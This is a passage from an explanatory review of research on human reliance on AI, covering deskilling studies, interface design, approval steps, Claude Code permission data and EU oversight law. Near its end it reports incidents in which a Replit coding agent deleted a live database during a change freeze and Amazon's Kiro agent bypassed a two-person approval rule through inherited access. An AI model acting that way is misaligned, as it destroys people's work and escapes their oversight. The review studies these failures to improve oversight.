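| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% | 19% vs 16% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% | 16% vs 10% |

People who had used the chatbot solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. In each, about half of the gap came from skipped problems and half from wrong answers. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which was the largest.

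The 16-point gap in the first experiment is the most striking result but also the least reliable. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. The exclusions removed 25% of the people who worked alone (41 of 163) and only 3% of those with the chatbot (six of 191).

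This could explain the whole gap. If the two groups started out alike, about 42 people in the chatbot group would have been excluded had they worked alone. If none of those 42 solved any of the final problems, the other 143 solved about 74%, slightly more than the group without the chatbot. That assumption is extreme, since a few of the 42 probably solved something, but the true effect was almost certainly smaller than 16 points.

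Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Everyone first attempted three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This time they lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions and still large enough to matter if it lasts.

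### Answers, hints and people who didn't ask

After the second experiment, the people given the chatbot reported how they had used it. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the group, solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had worked alone.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so this doesn't show that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had one. Both groups had done the fractions by themselves, so ignoring the chatbot is unlikely to have caused the 12-point difference. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with.

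Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the three problems at the start, but three easy problems can't distinguish a fairly able person from a very able one. The researchers say that this part of the analysis doesn't necessarily show cause and effect.

### Why did people do worse alone?

Missed practice probably explains part of it. People without the chatbot had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems before the final three, one of which was identical to a problem they had already seen. They also saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot had seen the same problems but had done none of the arithmetic and had no mistakes to learn from.

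People who had asked the chatbot for answers scored 10 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while people without the chatbot scored about the same on both. Liu and colleagues describe this as a decline, but two of the three final problems took more steps than the easy ones, so it isn't clear that anyone got worse at fractions. The people working alone may have improved enough to keep up with the harder problems, while those who copied answers didn't.

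Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results. Answering five short questions is unlikely to make an adult much better at reading, though people may have become used to questions about how the writer of one text would respond to another.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. A fraction problem that takes a minute would seem like more work to someone who has just received 11 answers within a few seconds each. This contrast fits the extra skipping, but it might wear off after a short break. The researchers tested people immediately afterward, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

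People may also have reacted to losing the chatbot. The instructions had mentioned that it wouldn't be available for some problems, but it disappeared without further warning. In the second and third experiments, the researchers gave the other group a panel of worked examples or reading tips and took that away too. This controls for the change in the screen but not fully for disappointment, because losing a few tips is much less annoying than losing a chatbot that answers every question.

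Some people with the chatbot may have thought that the interesting part of the study was over. The researchers had told them they were in an "AI-assisted learning condition" and encouraged them to use the chatbot. When it disappeared, they had three more problems to do for no extra pay. A schoolchild with an exam next week or an employee with an impatient customer would have a better reason to continue.

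Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could announce exactly when the chatbot will be taken away, pay for correct answers, or test people the next day. To control for missed practice, they could let people see the chatbot's answer only after they had worked out their own.

### Is it helplessness?

The experiments meet part of the standard that Hiroto and Seligman set. Liu and colleagues assigned people at random, gave them problems they could solve and recorded how often they gave up. But people with the chatbot had not experienced a lack of control, because they could get the right answer whenever they asked, and most did. The final problems were also of the same kind as the earlier ones, so we don't know whether those people would have given up sooner on other tasks, such as solving anagrams or fixing a printer.

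The second mechanism the researchers suggest is closer to helplessness. People who don't work on their own never find out what they can do, so they may underestimate themselves. This fits the newer theory, in which people need to discover that they have control. The mechanism is still only a suggestion, but researchers could test it by asking people, before they try the final problems, how many they expect to solve.

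For now, "reduced persistence" fairly describes the results of the first and third experiments, though people who had lost the chatbot still attempted at least 80% of the final problems in both.

### Losing a skill

A person can lose a skill without becoming helpless. Helplessness here means not attempting a task one could do well. A translator who has relied on software for ten years may confidently attempt an unfamiliar text without it, work hard all afternoon and still translate it poorly.

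Paying people generously for correct answers might help to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of skill. If the payment closed the gap between people who had used an assistant and people who hadn't, the problem would have been mainly effort. If people tried harder and still did worse, they would probably lack the skill. They might never have learned it, rather than lost it, a risk that Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in medical education. Liu's experiments can't show the loss of an established skill, because they lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people who already knew how to add fractions to forget.

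Research on experienced doctors is more relevant to working life than a test with three fraction problems, because the doctors are trained and their task matters. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at several centres who had been exposed to such software, and reported a risk that they would lose skill.

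However, the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class its evidence as correlational. When researchers compare doctors' unaided work before and after AI arrives, other things may have changed too. The doctors may be busier, or they may use the AI for some kinds of patient and examine a different mix without it, and either could affect how many growths they find. Even if the AI is responsible, doctors who have come to expect a mark on the screen may be searching less carefully but still be able to recognise a growth. They might recover in a week if the software broke down.

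A loss of skill would also matter while the software was still running. The bookkeeper who gets out of practice finds fewer of the errors in her assistant's invoices, and a doctor who gets out of practice could likewise overlook a growth that the software misses. But a hospital that always has the AI available may find more growths overall, even if its doctors have become somewhat worse at finding them without it. To weigh the loss of skill against this benefit, researchers would need to know how well doctors do with and without the AI, and how often they have to work without it.

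A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. Testing them again after a few weeks of unaided work would show whether any lost skill comes back.

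## Which designs keep people making the decision?

A bookkeeper who makes some decisions herself gets practice that she would lose if her software made them all. How many she makes depends partly on whether the software acts on its own, requires her approval first, or does nothing until she requests help.

### When should software act, ask or stay silent?

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He wanted to combine the two approaches Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier, so that either the person or the software could take the next step.

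Let p be the chance that the person wants the software to do something. Suppose acting saves her b seconds if she wants it and costs her h seconds if she doesn't. On average, acting gains her p × b − (1 − p) × h, and doing nothing gains her zero, so the software should act rather than do nothing when:

p > h ÷ (b + h)

When a writer starts a line with "1.", Word can turn it into a numbered list. Suppose this saves her 2 seconds if she wants a list and loses her 18 seconds if she doesn't, because she has to undo it and find her place again. Word should then make the list only if the chance that she wants one is above 18 ÷ (18 + 2), or 0.9.

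It could also ask her. If answering takes one second, asking gains her 2p − 1 seconds on average. The table compares the seconds she gains from each of the three options.

| Chance that she wants a list | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.2 | −10 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.4 |

Staying silent is best below 0.5, asking is best from 0.5 to about 0.94, and acting is best above that. But if the question took more than 1.8 seconds to answer, asking would never be the best option.

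Given these times, a feature that guesses right four times out of five would waste two seconds of the writer's time, on average, whenever it acted. Designers could improve its guesses. They could also reduce the time lost to wrong ones, which is another of Horvitz's principles. If Word highlighted the new list and put an undo button beside it, so that she lost only 3 seconds to an unwanted list, acting on the same guess would save her a second on average.

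Making changes easy to undo may also reduce over-reliance, since workers checking emissions figures in a study by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer wrong ones when rejecting took more work. But easy undo can't help someone who never notices the change, such as a geneticist whose software converted two gene names in a list of thousands.

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry.

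He applied the rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program, Outlook. LookOut estimated from the text of an email whether the reader would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her if she wanted help, or opened a partly completed appointment for her to edit. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing. It also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to read them. Users could set the thresholds at which LookOut asked or acted.

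Horvitz described how LookOut worked but didn't report whether people scheduled meetings better with it. The rule is also limited as a guard against automation bias, because p is the chance that someone wants help, not the chance that the help is right. A person who wants an appointment may still save one with the wrong date.

### What went wrong with the Office Assistant?

Horvitz had worked on this problem since 1993 in a Microsoft project called Lumière. *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 paper by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes their prototype for Excel, which estimated what a user needed from what she did, such as searching through several menus and then pausing. It offered help only when the estimated chance that she wanted it passed a threshold she had chosen. The help appeared in a small window, which disappeared with a brief apology if she ignored it.

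The team had first tested how well human experts could do this job. The experts sat in another room, watched people use Excel and typed advice to them. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system, but they often took it seriously even when it did not fit what they were trying to do, and they tried the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. An assistant that learns from what people accept could make the same mistake, because people may follow suggestions they have no use for.

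Microsoft released the Office Assistant, best known as the paperclip Clippy, with Office 97. It drew on Lumière but left out the threshold. It kept no lasting record of a user's skills, so it couldn't adjust its help to an expert. The part based on Lumière worked only when someone asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website, Horvitz says the unrequested tips came from "a relatively simple rule-based system". His team had worried that these tips would distract people. They had also designed a slider, always visible beside the advice, that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

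Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would turn the Assistant off by default, and said the new version was so easy to use that it didn't need one. The Assistant disappeared completely with Office 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today*.

The Assistant's history fits Horvitz's rule, since it interrupted people without estimating whether they wanted help. But Horvitz had an interest in blaming the part his team didn't design, and customers never got to compare the two versions. Timing was probably not the only problem. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes Swartz's Stanford student thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, as calling Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Swartz found that an assistant's label, appearance and manners also affected how people responded to it.

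### Does it help to make people think first?

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting substitute that had less. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

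Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation and in some cases a statement of the AI's confidence. The three forcing designs delayed it:

- **Answer first:** people chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

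The researchers analysed results from 199 online workers, each of whom used two of the designs. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. It also more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong. But people working without the AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over giving them a simple button.

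Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, they chose correctly in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by almost four percentage points. Forcing would still make sense where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

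### Why might people dislike a design that helps them?

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, though this is only a correlation. On average, people liked the forcing designs nearly as much as immediate advice (3.62 and 3.78 out of 5, not a significant difference), but they found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

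People might understandably come to dislike designs that make them answer before the AI does in daily use. If the AI is usually right, answering first adds work to every question but helps with only a few. People notice the extra work each time, but may never find out about the mistakes they avoided. A company that went by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the step that was preventing mistakes.

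People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people low in this trait are more likely to over-rely on AI. Buçinca's team found that cognitive forcing helped people high in the trait more, so the people most likely to over-rely may benefit least from it.

Software would burden people less if it made them think for themselves only in selected cases. For example, an invoicing program could ask the bookkeeper for her own estimate when a bill is unusually large, and let her approve the other bills as usual.

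### When do explanations help?

In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, a useful explanation reduces the effort of a check or raises its chance of finding an error. Suppose an assistant tells the bookkeeper that it has applied a customer's agreed discount. This sounds reassuring, but she still has to find the contract to check the claim. If the assistant shows the relevant line of the contract beside the invoice, she can do so in a few seconds.

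In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Someone could have caught the AI's mistake by noticing that the pasta on the plate was missing from the list. But the explanation's figures for carbohydrate and flavour were about the suggested replacements, so they didn't draw attention to the missing pasta. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations reduced over-reliance or increased it.

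Other research suggests that explanations often make little difference to people's accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites two experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations had only a small overall effect.

In a 2023 study, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Whether an explanation reduced over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to follow. People gain little from an explanation if the maze is easy, or if following the explanation is as hard as solving the maze themselves.

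Chatbots can produce a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Reading the reason takes time, and the reader may still have to look up every fact in it. A link to the exact passage that supports a claim is more useful, but only if the reader opens it.

### Do confidence figures help?

If an assistant states how likely it is to be right, people can spend their time checking the answers most likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a benefit in a much larger experiment they ran with a language model in 2024.

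About 2,000 people each judged whether 40 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer. For some statements, they also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates using statements with known answers, so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true.

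People judged 68.9% of statements correctly without the AI's probabilities and 72.3% with them. A simpler version that used only three probabilities did just as well, at 72.5%. When people saw the AI's probabilities, they spent about four seconds less on each statement and used outside sources less often. The researchers estimated that this reduced effort made little difference to the quality of people's own judgements.

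An ordinary chatbot that says it is "fairly sure" hasn't gone through the same adjustment. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models tend to sound confident and can't reliably express uncertainty. If a model is most confident about its worst mistakes, people who go by its confidence figures will check the wrong answers.

### Do warnings and training help?

General warnings made no clear difference in either the cockpit simulator or the 2026 writing experiments. A warning is a reminder to check more, but it doesn't make checking easier or show which answer is wrong.

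Training has worked somewhat better. In the simulator, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In Pakistan, flawed advice still misled doctors who had AI training.

### Should the AI decide the easy cases?

All of these designs leave the decision to a person. Agarwal and colleagues also tested what happens when the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The table shows their results. The figure for the AI alone is calculated from its probabilities.

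| Who decided | Did people see the AI's probabilities? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI | n/a | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with letting people decide everything with its help. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. For the remaining cases, showing people the AI's probabilities raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This makes sense, because people learn very little from a probability close to 50%.

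When the AI's probability was below about 33% or above 69%, people would have done better simply to follow it. They often didn't, so their main problem was under-reliance. The researchers concluded that people trusted the AI's figures about as much as they should have but were overconfident in their own judgement. In the first stage of the research, a separate group of 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

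This result seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's, in which people usually followed the chatbot even when it was wrong, but the experiments were set up differently. Shaw and Nave's participants asked for help with puzzles and received a definite answer with a reason. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw a number whether they wanted it or not, and could look for evidence themselves.

Having people answer first, so that their judgement can be combined with the AI's, seems to offer little extra accuracy over dividing the cases between people and the AI. The researchers calculated that a computer combining people's own ratings with the AI's probabilities in the best possible way would get 75.3% right, compared with the 74.9% that people and the AI achieved by dividing the cases.

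In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model that could search the web. On its own, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of cases between people and the model would still give people about 14% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's probabilities and decided every case themselves, estimated accuracy would be 83.0%. The researchers didn't test new participants, but assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024, whichever model it came from.

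### What does this assume?

The case for dividing the work this way depends on accurate probabilities. To adjust them, an organisation would need a good number of past cases with known answers, and new cases would have to resemble the old ones. Many decisions at work don't have an answer that anyone can look up later.

The researchers also predicted how each arrangement would perform by assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This worked well for most arrangements. But people who saw no probabilities got 68.9% right, compared with a predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people.

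The comparison also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Being 70% sure is a low bar for calling an AI "confident", since it will be wrong on about three in ten such statements. Letting the AI decide those statements makes sense if people would be wrong at least as often and it doesn't matter which mistakes occur. A newspaper might care much more about printing a false accusation than about leaving out a true one, so it would need different thresholds.

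These participants were also amateurs checking politically neutral statements. In earlier research by some of the same economists, professional radiologists judged their own abilities fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI. The best division of work could therefore differ for experts.

Finally, the experiment couldn't measure what happens to people who see only the hard cases for months, because the typical participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes. Those people would lose the practice that easy cases provide, and might become worse at the hard ones.

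## Does a human approval step catch the software's mistakes?

An organisation can let software handle every case and have a person approve each result, instead of dividing the cases between the two. This is a common version of the "human in the loop", in which a person must review or approve what a system does. A manager might sign off a list of job applicants that software has rejected, or a programmer might click "yes" before an AI assistant runs a command.

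### What does a reviewer need?

Suppose recruitment software rejects 200 applicants and a manager has to approve the list. To catch a wrong rejection, she needs to see the applications themselves, not just the scores. She needs the competence to recognise a good applicant, the time to read 200 applications, and the authority to overturn a rejection. She also needs a reason to look. If her employer judges her by how quickly she fills posts, and nobody hears about the good applicants she turned away, she loses nothing by approving the list unread.

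Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking when a person can reliably prevent harm. She must have some way to act on the risk, know when to use it, be able to carry it through, and want to. Someone whose stop button doesn't work fails the first condition. The third requires attention as well as freedom. If someone supervises a fleet of self-driving cars and almost nothing happens, her mind will wander however conscientious she is.

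A reviewer who lacks any one of these things may catch very few mistakes. A manager who has full authority to change a list but only ten minutes to review it will approve much the same list as one who has all week but can't change it.

### Do people improve on the software's answers?

An approval step makes decisions more accurate only if the person and the software together do better than the software alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

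On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows how the second comparison varied.

| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
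| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not significant) |

The first two rows matter most for an approval step. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. People alone got 55% of the reviews right. When they had the final say over the AI, they got 69% right, four points worse than the AI alone. People alone got 81% of the birds right, and people with the AI got 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

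To catch the software's mistakes, a reviewer should probably know the task better than the software does. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so people probably have that advantage on fewer tasks now. In the fact-checking estimates, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did better alone than when people made the final decisions.

However, organisations often add an approval step to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten routine answers and stops one catastrophic one lowers the accuracy rate but may still be well worth employing. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

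Berger, Burton and colleagues think the averages are too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025). In a May 2026 update, they re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found only ten with experiments in which participants were given the right answer after each case.

The difference was clearest when the AI explained its advice. People who got explanations without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Those who got both did better by 0.30, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This fits the idea that people need to find out when an explanation has misled them. But the researchers compared different studies, none of which varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could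 explain the gap. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, wrong advice reduced the share of right answers by about as much with feedback and rewards as without them.

If feedback matters, people in many approval steps are less likely to catch the software's mistakes, because they don't find out whether their decisions were right. A hiring manager, for example, never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

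### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued that requiring human review can not only fail to help but also do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some required human oversight to be "meaningful".

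Green's first objection is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same risk score. Overruling the software isn't necessarily a mistake, since the software ignores some things a judge has to consider, but that doesn't easily explain the racial difference.

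Green's second objection, which follows from his first, is that if people wrongly believe review works, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard and required that they see a list of concerns about the program. Green points out that the court gave judges conflicting guidance, praising such tools for their accuracy while warning that they could be full of errors. He adds that review shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the software to front-line staff who had little say in the choice.

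He wants a government agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers and leaving the software to decide.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because researchers have also found operators who caught errors by automated systems, and have learned something about what helps operators do so. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Vaccaro's analysis, which came later, also counts against the general claim that people can't improve on software.

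These replies weaken Green's first objection but leave the second largely intact. If review works in Allegheny County and fails in London, a legislature that requires it everywhere without testing it can't know where it will work. The mixed evidence is a good reason to adopt one part of his proposal, that agencies show their own reviewers catch mistakes.

### What happens when an assistant asks permission?

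The software discussed so far only gives advice, but an AI agent can also act, for example by editing files or sending messages, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads about it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

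We can't tell whether this is as careless as it sounds without knowing how many requests users should have refused. Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programmer | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Second programmer | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

The first programmer caught everything and the second caught almost nothing, yet their approval rates are identical. A perfect reviewer would have approved 99%.

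Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more carefully. That may be true, but plans probably also deserve rejection more often, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted.

A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers weren't told what the study was measuring, and the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

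These testers worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, so people working on their own code would probably be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have occurred partly because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

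Anthropic also tested the same commands with "auto mode", in which a second piece of software checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it missed. Requiring human approval as well would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, assuming that people behaved the same way with the automatic check in place.

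Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the comparison, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is probably sensible if such requests are rare enough for people to keep reading them.

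### Do experienced users check less?

Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changed as people used Claude Code more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

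That reading is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users and may have supervised Claude differently from the start. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions either group missed.

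Watching works only if the person can stop the action in time or undo it afterwards. Anthropic estimates that just 0.8% of actions by agents on its public platform appear irreversible, but stepping in later doesn't help with those. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 reported incidents and describes one from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database. The company's founder had ordered a freeze on changes and learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

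An approval rule can also fail because the agent bypasses it, so reviewers never see the change. In another of their cases, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An Amazon service in mainland China then went down for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues found every type of failure both when people were involved at each step and when the agent worked mostly alone. Collections of incidents leave out cases where a reviewer quietly prevented harm, so we can't use them to measure how often approval works. They are still a reason to check which actions an agent can take without asking and how carefully people answer when it asks.

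### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for selecting staff or assessing borrowers. Article 14 requires companies that provide such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025).

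The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

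When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate checks probably work better than sharing the task, as the crews in Skitka's simulator did.

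These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law allows such decisions in some circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand that a human intervene. In 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone.

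Green criticises rules like the GDPR's because an organisation may be able to avoid them by adding someone who approves whatever the software recommends. California's rule will have the same weakness if a manager's signature on a recommendation they haven't read counts as a human decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR's rule harder to avoid when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

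Some European guidance recommends that regulators treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But the reviewer of an accurate system ought to agree with it nearly every time, just as a programmer ought to approve nearly every harmless command. An organisation could also pass this test by having its reviewers overrule the software at random.

### Can a duty to be aware of a bias reduce it?

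The results on warnings and training suggest that telling people about automation bias helps only a little. A reviewer who understands the bias may still not know which of 200 rejections is wrong.

If providers and deployers respond to this part of Article 14 by just adding a paragraph to the manual, it will probably change very little. It could even let an employer blame the reviewer because she had read the paragraph. The duties on competence, authority and support are more promising because they change what she can do. Neither article expressly requires that she have enough time, but an employer who gives her three seconds per case would struggle to claim to be supporting her.

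Article 14 could do more if regulators asked for evidence that reviewers catch errors. An organisation could occasionally slip a known mistake into the queue, record whether the reviewer stops it, and tell her the result. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. These tests would give reviewers some of the feedback they normally lack and a reason to look at the next case. The results would also show their employer when the approval step had stopped working.

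## What does deferring to software do to human agency?

A reviewer who stops every planted error has some power over what the software does. People who worry about AI and human agency usually want more for her than that, but they use "agency" for at least four things:

1. Feeling in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency. It is the feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects.
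2. Being in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define this as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.
3. Being the author of a result, such as a letter or a plan, because its content came from you.
4. Directing your life by aims you endorse, meaning aims you would stand by if you thought about them. This is often called autonomy.

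Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a message ending her relationship, reads it and presses "send". She feels in control because she pressed the button, and she is in control because the relationship ended as she wanted, but she didn't write the message. Whether she is directing her own life depends on what happened earlier. If she decided to leave months ago and only wanted help with the wording, she is. If she was happy until she told the assistant about one quarrel and it called her partner "toxic", it is much less clear, even though she sent the same message.

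People can also misjudge how much control they have. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) mentions that people bet more when they start a gamble themselves, even if the odds are the same. At a Ouija board, by contrast, people move the pointer with their own hands but feel that they aren't moving it.

### How do researchers measure the feeling?

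When someone presses a button and hears a beep shortly afterwards, she tends to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the interval seems shorter. If a machine moves her finger, the interval tends to seem longer than it was. Psychologists call the shortening intentional binding, and many treat it as a sign of the sense of agency.

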